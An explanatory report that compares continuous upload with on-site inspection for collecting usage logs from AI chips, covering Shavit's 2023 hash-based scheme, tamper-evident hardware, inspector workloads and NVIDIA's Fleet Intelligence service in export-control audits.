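# Continuous upload versus on-site retrieval of AI chip usage logs

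## Usage logs on AI chips and the two ways to collect them

An AI chip can keep a usage log, which records what the chip did and when. The log may contain only power readings, or it may contain fingerprints of the chip's memory. An outsider can collect it in two ways. Continuous upload sends the log over a network, at short, regular intervals, to the company that sold the chip or to a regulator. On-site retrieval leaves the log in storage until an inspector collects it, either at the facility or from hardware that its owner has brought to an inspection site. The operator is the organization that runs the chips, and the verifier is whoever wants to check the logs, whether a vendor, a regulator, a foreign state or an international body.

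### Accelerators, clusters and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic used in AI. The best-known examples are NVIDIA's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), such as the H100. These chips train neural networks, which consist of very long lists of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network does well on its data. One complete course of training is called a training run.

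A large network has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split them among many accelerators, which exchange results over very fast links after each step. A group of accelerators joined this way is called a cluster. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large runs that use hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centers that house tens of thousands of accelerators.

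For a sense of scale, take an example cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and used at 40% of that rate. The 10^15 is the figure Shavit takes for an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. The 40% is an assumption, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. The cluster then performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second,

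or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. Shavit puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, at 3.14 × 10^23 operations, and that of Google's PaLM (2022) at 2.56 × 10^24. The example cluster could repeat GPT-3's training in a little over two hours and PaLM's in about 18.

### Why governments and vendors want the records

A visitor to a data center can't tell what the machines are computing. Shavit points out that training a beneficial model and training a harmful one take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A government can ask the company what it is running, but Heim and colleagues warn that self-reports may be unreliable because AI companies have growing incentives to obscure their results.

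Export control is the most immediate use for these logs. For years the main concern was where the chips ended up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule issued in November 2026, also covers who uses them. It requires a license for advanced chips in foreign data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a listed group of countries that includes China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a US measure of computing capacity. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their use changes, according to the same article. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch,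 puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. If the example cluster consisted of H100s, its operator would exceed the threshold by renting less than 1% of it to such companies.

The rule requires exporters to keep records of how the data center checks who its customers are and who owns them. A usage log would instead show how heavily the chips were used, so the verifier would still need the customer records to learn who was using them.

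Other rules would apply to training itself. Shavit lists a duty to report large runs, bans or approval requirements for runs that look too dangerous, and a requirement to add safety measures to the finished model. These rules need different evidence. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could probably use data they mostly already have to work out a workload's type and how much computing it used. But they say nobody can currently verify what text a model was trained on without direct access to the customer's code and data.

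Chip makers have their own reasons to collect usage logs. They want to diagnose faults, and they have to show that their products haven't been diverted. In a release of 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. The service covers over 100,000 data-center GPUs, about as many as the example cluster holds. NVIDIA also said in the release that it would continue to check customer sites after shipment, so it already uses both remote and physical methods, at least to verify where its chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to verify chip locations and would accept site inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí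 puede rastrear* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review.

### Three kinds of record

**Counters** are the least detailed kind of usage log. They are a form of telemetry, the measurements that a machine reports about itself. The software agent that NVIDIA (2026) publishes for Fleet Intelligence reads each GPU's power, temperature, clock speeds, utilization and memory use. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists more specific measurements, such as the megabytes of memory in use, the nanoseconds the chip spent slowed down by heat, and the number of memory errors it has corrected. The list also includes each GPU's serial number, which ties the readings to a specific physical device.

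A verifier can use the counters to estimate roughly how much computing a cluster did. If every chip in the example cluster showed 40% use for 30 days, the verifier could infer about 10^26 operations. The estimate is rough because a chip can be busy without doing much useful arithmetic. The counters also don't record which model the chips were working on.

**Hashes of memory contents** are short fingerprints of the data in a chip's memory. A hash of the weights corresponds to one exact state of one network. On its own, it reveals less than a temperature curve does, but it becomes useful when the verifier later asks the operator to produce the data that match. Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring training relies on hashes of this kind.

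**Memory contents** are the most detailed record. A weight snapshot is a copy of the part of a network held in one chip's memory at one moment. With snapshots and the training data, a verifier could rerun part of the training and compare results. But the weights are also what the operator most wants to keep from competitors and foreign governments. Snapshots are also large. One example in NVIDIA's documentation is a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so a full copy of that memory would be more than a billion times larger than its hash.

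### Hashes, signatures, attestation and nonces

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. If one bit of the data changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a second set of data with the same hash. Shavit writes h = H(ω), where ω is the weights on one chip and H is a publicly agreed hash function. Once the verifier has h, the operator can't pass off other weights as ω. The hash also hides the data if they are too varied to guess. Weights easily are, but anyone could recover a temperature reading by hashing every plausible temperature and looking for the match.

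A digital signature shows where a record came from. The chip holds a private key that should never leave it, and anyone may have the matching public key. The chip uses the private key to compute a signature over the record, and the verifier checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has altered the record since it was signed, the check fails. A valid signature does not show that the record was correct when the chip signed it.

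Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The verifier compares the reported firmware with an approved version. If the two match and the approved version logs properly, the verifier has some reason to rely on the logs. Attestation is available commercially. NVIDIA describes an agent that gathers evidence of a GPU's integrity and signs it using certificates held on the device.

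An operator could reuse an old signed statement to hide a change to a chip. For example, it might save a valid attestation in March, change the firmware, and submit the March attestation every week after that. To prevent this, the verifier generates a new random number, called a nonce, for each request, and the chip must include it in what it signs. An old attestation would contain the wrong number. A similar exchange can help check a chip's location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a check in which a server at a known place sends a signal and the chip returns its authenticated identity. The delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

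### One record, two routes

Suppose one accelerator in the example cluster is twelve days into a training run. At a random moment, its firmware briefly pauses training and computes a hash of the weights in memory. It adds the time and a sequence number, signs the result and stores it. The weights go to storage that the operator controls. Continuous upload and on-site retrieval both start with these steps.

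Under continuous upload, the machine that hosts the chip sends the signed record to the verifier's server within minutes. The server checks the signature and confirms that the running number follows the last one. In a strict version described by Shavit, the chip may not resume work until the server has acknowledged receipt. This prevents the operator from evading the check by simply unplugging the cable, but it also makes the operator's work depend on a network link. A less strict system would record locally and send later, known as store and forward, so that a broken link delays records without losing them.

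Under on-site retrieval, the record may stay for weeks in memory that keeps its contents without power and that only the firmware can write to. In Shavit's procedure, the inspector first confirms that the serial number belongs to the chip the verifier asked to see, then reads out the hashes and examines the chip for signs of physical tampering. An operator who doesn't want foreign inspectors in the building could send the server, with its storage drives removed, to a neutral site.

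With either method, the verifier gets a hash and still has to ask the operator which weights it belongs to and how the operator produced them.

### Truth, completeness and timing

People tend to run three questions together when they discuss such systems. Is the record true? Is it complete? How soon does it arrive?

Usage logs can easily be true but incomplete. Suppose the operator of the example cluster uploads flawless records every minute from 90,000 chips and nothing from the other 10,000. Those 10,000 chips could still repeat GPT-3's training in about 22 hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists confirming that a declared workload was what the operator said as a separate goal for a verifier from ruling out major undeclared workloads on known clusters, and lists ruling out undeclared clusters as a further goal.

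The choice of route mostly determines timing. Reporting latency is the time from an event on the chip until the verifier has a usable finding about it. Upload can cut the transport part of that to minutes, whereas retrieval can take as long as the gap between visits. Fast transport doesn't guarantee a fast finding, because a hash that arrives in one minute is of little use until the operator has supplied the matching data and someone has checked it.

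The collection method has a weaker effect on whether the logs are accurate, and each method has an advantage. Shavit would ideally have chips report remotely, but he concedes that an adversary with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation and firmware checks. He argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from a later inspection, which favors on-site visits. The advantage of upload is that the operator can no longer destroy or replace a record once it is on the verifier's server.

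Checking that the logs are complete involves a similar tradeoff. With regular uploads, a verifier notices the same day that a chip has stopped reporting, but can't tell whether the cause is a fault or concealment. An on-site inspector may find the gap a month late, but can count the machines in the room. Neither method detects chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about. To address that, Shavit proposes tracking chips through the supply chain, starting from the few factories that make them.

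### What today's chips record

Today's accelerators expose a lot of telemetry, and some can attest to their identity and firmware, but no tamper-proof usage log is in general use. NVIDIA's agent is software that runs on the operator's own host machine, and the signed evidence NVIDIA describes covers the integrity of the GPU. It is not a protected history of what the GPU computed. In its November 2026 release, NVIDIA presents Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify the identity and location of chips and does not mention logging their workloads.

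*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats attestation as an existing feature to build on, but lists accurate logging of accelerator operations among the problems that still need research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, describes proposals for on-chip metering. One would scatter small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, to count down an allowance of authorized computation. Another would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip.

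Verifying a chip's location is simpler than logging its use, but even that was disputed in 2026. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the Chip Security Act's location requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had said privately that they could meet the requirements but had put nothing in writing, according to Infobae. NVIDIA did not confirm his account. By 30 November, NVIDIA was publicly offering Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the location of their chips for US government audits. New hardware for logging use would only help with new chips. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of accelerators, many of which lacked the security features his scheme needs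 and perhaps could not be retrofitted.

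## Logs held on the chip and read by inspectors: Shavit's 2023 proposal

Shavit's scheme needs fairly ordinary security features. The chip must run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, it must be able to sign messages, and the firmware must be able to interrupt the chip and read its memory. Shavit designed the scheme to catch an operator that would break a rule on training only if it could still appear to comply, which cryptographers call a covert adversary. The scheme does not cover operators willing to break the rule openly, small training runs, or consumer graphics cards.

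### From the chip's memory to a stored hash

At every tick of the chip's clock, the firmware has a tiny chance of raising an interrupt, which briefly freezes the chip for a snapshot of its weights. In Shavit's worked example, this happens about once every ten days on each chip. The timing has to be unpredictable because an operator that knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in harmless weights beforehand and restore the real ones afterwards.

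During the pause, the firmware hashes the weights for the verifier and leaves the full snapshot with the operator. Finding the weights is difficult because different training programs keep them in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests that the operator declare where they are and that the chip also log the compiled program, so that the verifier can check the declaration afterwards. It is also hard to tell whether a chip is training a network, since the same hardware runs climate models and other scientific work. Shavit concedes that some chips would have to be exempt until someone finds a reliable test. This would weaken the guarantee considerably, because it would cover only the chips that the operator lets the verifier monitor.

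An operator might also run old firmware that doesn't log, then install the logging version shortly before an inspection. The chip therefore has to block the reinstallation of earlier versions. It may also have to attest remotely, well before the visit, that it has been updated, so a design based on on-site inspection may still need some remote communication between visits.

### Where the hash goes

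Shavit offers two places to store the hash, one of which is protected memory on the chip itself. This option suits a data center with no connection to the outside world. The hashes take up very little space, about 1.2 kilobytes a year at one every ten days.

The chip can instead send each signed hash to a central server that the verifier trusts, and it cannot resume work until the server acknowledges the hash. The chip therefore stops working if the operator deliberately blocks the message or if a cable breaks by accident.

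If the example cluster loses its link to the server, the amount of work that stops depends on whether the chips are working together. Suppose each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. If every chip has a separate job, just under 10% of them stop during the first day and about half have stopped after a week. In a single training run, one stopped chip soon stops all the others, because they exchange results after each step. Among 100,000 chips, one is due to take a snapshot about every nine seconds. The whole run would therefore stop soon after the link failed, once the first chip to take a snapshot had to wait for its acknowledgement.

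Pausing for snapshots slows the run even when the network is working. If every snapshot held up the whole run for one second, the cluster would lose more than a tenth of its time. Copying and hashing take time whether the hash stays on the chip or is uploaded, and waiting for a server adds more. Shavit therefore wants snapshots to be as rare as possible, since operators would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one. But if snapshots are too rare, an inspector may examine a chip from a forbidden run and find no trace of it.

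The waiting rule also lets the verifier stop the operator's work by withholding acknowledgements. An intruder who took over the server could do the same. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that a monitoring agency with powers over chips would attract attackers who want to disrupt legitimate work. A company might accept that risk under its own government's rules, but a state is much less likely to accept it from a rival.

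With on-chip storage, training can continue through an outage, and the hash stays on the chip. The verifier gets the information later, which matters most if it wants to stop a training run before it finishes. It can still receive some information between inspections, because in Shavit's full procedure the operator periodically reports the hashes from its chips. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips against those reports. As in a financial audit, refusing to cooperate would look like a sign of guilt.

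### Matching the hash to a training run

The operator must keep a training transcript to show how it produced the hashed weights. The transcript consists of the settings (including the random seed), the training data in the order it was used, and full copies of the weights from various points in the run.

The method relies on training being nearly deterministic. The same settings and the same data in the same order produce almost the same weights, and an unrelated run is extremely unlikely to arrive at those weights because there are so many possible ones. So if a transcript leads to the logged weights, it is plausibly the true one. The verifier can then use it to work out how much computing the run used and what kind of data the operator trained on.

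Repeating the entire run would take as much computation as the original. Shavit instead adapts Proof-of-Learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for establishing who trained a model. The verifier picks pairs of consecutive copies of the weights, repeats the training steps between them, and checks that the result is close to the later copy. An exact match isn't possible because small differences in how the hardware computes build up.

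Operators won't want to hand over their weights and data, so this check would take place on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides accept, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The verifier supplies the hashes and the operator supplies the data behind them. The cluster confirms that the data matches the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and reports only whether the operator passed.

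Checking training transcripts is the least finished part of the proposal. Other researchers have already fooled the 2021 method with fake transcripts. Shavit's version of the problem is harder because the operator knows the real transcript and might use more computing power to forge one than it used for the training run. One possible defense is to have the chip log a hash of the settings and data before training starts, when the operator can't yet know which weights the firmware will capture. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this to online reinforcement learning, where the training data don't exist in advance. He leaves a provably secure method to future research.

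Skilled engineers might also need a lot of time to check that a workload doesn't conceal something forbidden, according to Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Petrie and Aarne suggest that the operator could keep its logs on site and release them only after an incident, or that regulators could get access after a fixed delay, when the secrets in the logs are less valuable.

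### Why inspectors would still have to visit

Shavit thinks that remote reports might be enough to deter most operators. He wants on-site inspections because a few operators could use their physical access to defeat a chip's protections. The chip could then sign false reports that a remote server could not distinguish from true ones.

An inspector examining the chip in person could look for the damage that most such attacks leave, especially if the manufacturer uses packaging that shows when someone has opened it. An adversary trying to stay covert would risk exposure by leaving such damage on a chip that might be in the next sample.

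This argument is about the condition of the chip, so it also applies when the hashes go to a server. The verifier can't tell from an uploaded record whether the chip was intact when it produced that record. Against a capable adversary, inspectors would still have to visit under continuous upload, but they wouldn't have to collect the log.

The inspector first checks the chip's serial number, which also shows that the operator hasn't secretly resold the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns, however, that a basic serial number isn't secure against an adversary, and suggests securing the chip's identity with a private key or with physical irregularities that nobody can copy. The inspector then compares the stored hashes with the operator's reports and looks for tampering, especially with the mechanism that rejects unsigned firmware.

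All this can happen at the data center, which makes sense if several of the selected chips are in the same building. Shavit expects security-conscious operators to prefer the neutral site because it keeps inspectors out of their data centers. Sending servers there would leave the cluster without them, and the inspector would not see the room they came from or anything else in it.

### How many inspectors it would take

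Shavit estimated in 2023 that about 232 inspectors could handle chip inspections worldwide. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year, or 2.3% of the total, and he assumed that each inspector could check at least a thousand a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

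The number of chips that inspectors must sample depends heavily on the size of the training run the verifier wants to catch. For ten million H100s, Shavit calculates that they would have to sample 2.43 million chips a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3's, but only about 6,000 to catch one of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. If each inspector checks a thousand chips a year, the smaller run would require 2,430 inspectors and the larger one about six.

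Shavit's figure of ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022. The real stock has since passed ten million. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware. But these chips are much slower on average than the ones Shavit imagined, and if inspectors sample fast chips more often than slow ones, their workload depends on total computing capacity. Shavit's ten million chips would have the computing capacity of 30 million H100s. Epoch AI put the real total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By Shavit's method, about half of his 232 inspectors would have been enough for that capacity.

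Those inspectors wouldn't have been enough for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the stock rose from 5 million to 15 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and additions kept growing at that rate, the total would be about 40 million by the end of 2026. The same calculation would then give roughly 310 inspectors, which is still close to the size of the IAEA's inspectorate.

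The estimate therefore has a bigger problem than the growth in chips. Its rate of a thousand chips a year, or four or five every working day, is assumed rather than measured. The estimate also leaves out the people who would check the transcripts.

A random sample also requires a list of chips to draw from. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Fewer than 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization could perform 10^25 operations in 30 days.

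### Would an inspector notice the tampering?

Under Shavit's assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations spread over 30 days would occupy about 1,300 of the ten million chips. Inspectors would check only two or three of those chips in that time. If the operator had altered all 1,300 and inspectors recognized an altered chip only half the time, the chance of catching the run would fall from 90% to about 70%. Extra visits would not help if inspectors could not detect the alterations.

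Petrie and Aarne partly support his position. They argue that if the aim is to verify past use, an enclosure around the chip only needs to show tampering, as long as someone can inspect it. Such an enclosure would probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so engineers could build it sooner. They acknowledge that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data center's accelerators without detection. An operator might not need a large share, though. The 1,300 chips in the example would be little more than 1% of the cluster.

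O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on protecting hardware concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices. Engineers have not yet tested the existing protections extensively on AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts and have much more complicated packaging. This complexity makes a chip's security features harder for an attacker to find, but also makes anything an attacker has hidden harder to detect. Shavit's claim about visible damage therefore seems safer for seals and enclosures than for the silicon itself.

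*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. That rating covers visits to data centers, factories and storage sites generally; examining a chip for hidden changes is more demanding. The survey also describes an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level includes destructive tests on samples of hardware. Brundage and colleagues say the highest levels are not yet feasible. If inspectors had to destroy every chip they sampled, a year of inspections on Shavit's scale would use up several billion dollars' worth of chips, based on Epoch AI's price of tens of thousands of dollars per chip.

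Enclosures also bring practical problems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice, and pointed out that cooling and very fast data links must pass through the enclosure's wall. O'Gara and colleagues add that a sealed enclosure may keep the operator from repairing a faulty chip. If the enclosure reacts to tampering automatically, even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips.

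Chips that react to tampering could need fewer visits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which opening the enclosure would erase the private key the chip uses to sign its claims. The chip could then no longer send valid reports, and the verifier would notice remotely. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate any accelerator that misses one. If such enclosures were reliable, the physical-access argument for visits would be much weaker.

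Protections against tampering are not that reliable yet, at least against states. Petrie and Aarne judge that the best current enclosures are very difficult to get around, but that a state could probably do it, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. They are more optimistic about domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break the protections. Even the security features of existing chips may be good enough for remote reports in that setting. Between rival states, there is still a case for visits by inspectors, though it is unclear whether occasional visits would be enough.

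Some later proposals for agreements between states don't rely on occasional visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have inspectors and tamper-proof cameras verify chip use continuously, and would require operators to switch off any hardware that can't be verified well enough this way. Koopmanschap and Barten also start with inspectors who have ongoing access to the chips, and see methods like Shavit's as a way to reduce the cost of monitoring while permitted work continues. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) collects evidence outside the chip by recording the data entering and leaving the cluster, so neither side has to trust a processor the other might have altered.

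## Telemetry sent to the vendor: NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already runs a continuous upload service, though a far less demanding one than Shavit's. The operator installs a small agent program on each server that holds GPUs. The agent reads the chips' counters and sends the readings to Fleet Intelligence, a cloud service that NVIDIA manages. NVIDIA designed the service to help operators find overheating chips, failing memory and idle machines. In November 2026 the company gave it a second purpose, helping to show that exported chips are still where they should be.

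### What the agent sends

NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, meaning that it can report on a GPU but can't change how the GPU runs. The source code is public, and an operator can write sample output to a file to see what would leave the building. NVIDIA's *Configuration* gives the default timing and the limits within which the operator can change it:

| Task | Default | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
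| Sending readings | Every minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Checking the health of components | Every minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Reporting the hardware inventory | Every hour | 5 minutes or longer |
| Attesting to each GPU's integrity | Every 24 hours | 5 minutes or longer |
| Keeping readings on the server itself | For 24 hours | 1 minute or longer |

These defaults suit fault-finding better than auditing. Each export covers only the last minute, and the agent retries a failed export up to three times. If the link failed for an hour, NVIDIA's record would probably have a gap of about an hour, and the operator's own copy would expire a day later. An operator can lengthen these periods. It could also send readings once a day without changing the one-minute window, and NVIDIA would then apparently get only one minute of readings per day.

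A long silence would at least be visible, because the agent signals that it is running with each export and the dashboard shows when each machine last checked in. NVIDIA's release notes, *Fleet Intelligence*, list some bugs that someone counting chips for export control might mistake for missing or invented hardware. Before version 1.3, the inventory could show duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. Before version 1.4, one GPU that the monitoring software couldn't detect could stop the agent from sending the initial inventory of the whole server.

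### The daily integrity check

Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the agent has each supported GPU attest to its firmware and configuration. The agent sends the result to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares it with reference values that NVIDIA creates when it builds the firmware. Fleet Intelligence then records a pass or a fail.

Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's two newest generations. Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, send telemetry without attestation.

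Ordinary readings have much weaker protection than a chip's signed statements. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent obtains an access token when the operator enrolls it, and uses the stored credentials for its exports. The token shows that the sender has enrolled, but not that a chip produced the readings. An operator with full control of the server could presumably alter the public source code and send invented temperatures or utilization figures, but couldn't forge a Blackwell chip's signed statement without that chip's private key. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that a particular Blackwell chip answered on a particular day, but much less confident about how busy it was. For an H100, the auditor has to rely on the operator's word for both.

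### How delay limits where a chip can be

A passed integrity check doesn't show where the chip is. The agent's location field, the compute zone, is an optional label that the operator supplies at enrollment, so an operator could enter "Malaysia" for a server in Shanghai.

Measuring delay gives better evidence. In December 2025 an NVIDIA official described software that would approximate a chip's location from communication delays with servers run by NVIDIA, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies

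d ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. The chip can be at most 150 kilometers away for every millisecond of delay. The real distance is usually much shorter, because light travels about a third slower in optical fiber, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to compute its signature.

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of Singapore. It can't be in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometers away, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the limit is 6,000 kilometers, so the chip could be in Malaysia or Shanghai. A reply may be slow because the chip is far away or because the network is congested.

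The operator can slow a reply down but can't speed it up. To make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Malaysia, the operator would have to extract the chip's private key and use it to sign replies from a machine near Singapore. Delay checks therefore depend on attestation. Transformer describes a successful demonstration of delay checks on H100s, which are Hopper chips, so the lack of attestation for Hopper is a limit of Fleet Intelligence rather than of the chips.

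The method is cheap but imprecise. Transformer cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to identify the country, which is mostly what export control requires, but not to confirm that a chip is in the building named on a license.

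It is also unclear whether NVIDIA will use delay measurements in the audits it now wants to support. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company hasn't said how it will verify location.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". According to Infobae, the company confirmed to Reuters that it could tell which country chips were in but didn't say whether this would help against smuggling. NVIDIA made the service generally available on 11 May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026).

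Bloomberg reported on 6 November 2026 that new cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enroll in Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains, so NVIDIA had some leverage even while the tool was formally voluntary.

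The wider requirement followed on 30 November, when NVIDIA said it would make neoclouds outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the aim is to verify which chips these companies have, and where, when the Commerce Department carries out audits.

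NVIDIA gave no start date. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company also hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a provider that doesn't comply. The 100,000 GPUs already covered are about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count, which also includes chips from other makers.

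The requirement also leaves out buyers that aren't cloud companies. An investigation by C4ADS, a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, found that restricted chips were reaching China through research initiatives and shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware. A shell company that doesn't rent out GPUs would presumably not count as a neocloud.

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited the new requirement as one of the company's steps against smuggling. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). He also acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China, but insisted that the company had never knowingly diverted its technology (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

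### Who can see the data

Press accounts disagree about what data NVIDIA receives. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as saying that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia". Tom's Hardware says that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. But Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that NVIDIA can see whether its chips appear in regions where they are not allowed.

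According to NVIDIA's documentation, the telemetry goes to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages, and the attestation evidence goes to another NVIDIA service. Fleet Intelligence analyzes the telemetry to recommend repairs, so NVIDIA's computers must be able to read it. TechCrunch's statement therefore can't be literally true of where the data go, though it may be true of what NVIDIA's staff look at. The documentation describes dashboards for the customer, with separate alert rules for a cloud provider and its tenants. The only data NVIDIA mentions gathering for its own use are "anonymous signals" and other information about faults, which it uses to predict failures.

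The same distinction probably explains the disagreement about location. NVIDIA's servers receive the compute-zone labels and the internet address each export comes from, though an operator can hide that address by using a proxy. NVIDIA could also measure network delays, so it can probably estimate where most enrolled chips are. Its terms with a specific customer determine whether it may locate that customer's chips and share the result.

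NVIDIA does not describe any direct feed to the Commerce Department. Since version 1.5, a customer can request an inventory report as a PDF digitally signed by NVIDIA. An official could use the signature to confirm that the report came from NVIDIA and that nobody had altered it, but not that its location labels were correct. If audits worked this way, NVIDIA would receive readings every minute, while the government would see only what the operator handed over. For the government, that would be closer to on-site retrieval than to continuous upload.

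### What the operator still controls

Jacobs thought an opt-in tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. The November requirement partly addresses this, at least for foreign neoclouds. But a company that has to install the agent still runs it on its own servers. It can turn off the inventory reports or the attestation with a line in a settings file, and it can remove the agent's credentials and stop all exports with a single command. The GPUs still work normally, whereas a chip in Shavit's strict version of remote reporting stops working if it can't deliver its hash.

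On 30 November the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that servers with Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. If that customer had enrolled the servers on arrival and removed the agent before shipping them on, NVIDIA would have had their serial numbers and the date each machine last checked in. That would have been a useful lead only if someone had followed it up. If the new owner had left the agent running, delay measurements might have shown that the chips had moved. If the customer had never enrolled the servers, NVIDIA would have received no telemetry from them.

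The value of the service therefore depends on what NVIDIA does when a chip stops reporting. Machines often go offline for repairs or because a customer has left. NVIDIA hasn't said that it will compare its sales records with the enrolled serial numbers and ask about every chip that is missing for more than a few days, but doing so would make smuggling enrolled chips considerably riskier.

### Who rents the chip and what it computes

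Even an accurate inventory would not show who is using a chip. A company in China can rent computing power in Malaysia without importing any hardware, and the chips would still pass the integrity check every day. The Commerce Department's remote access rule covers this activity. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centers already above its threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a license.

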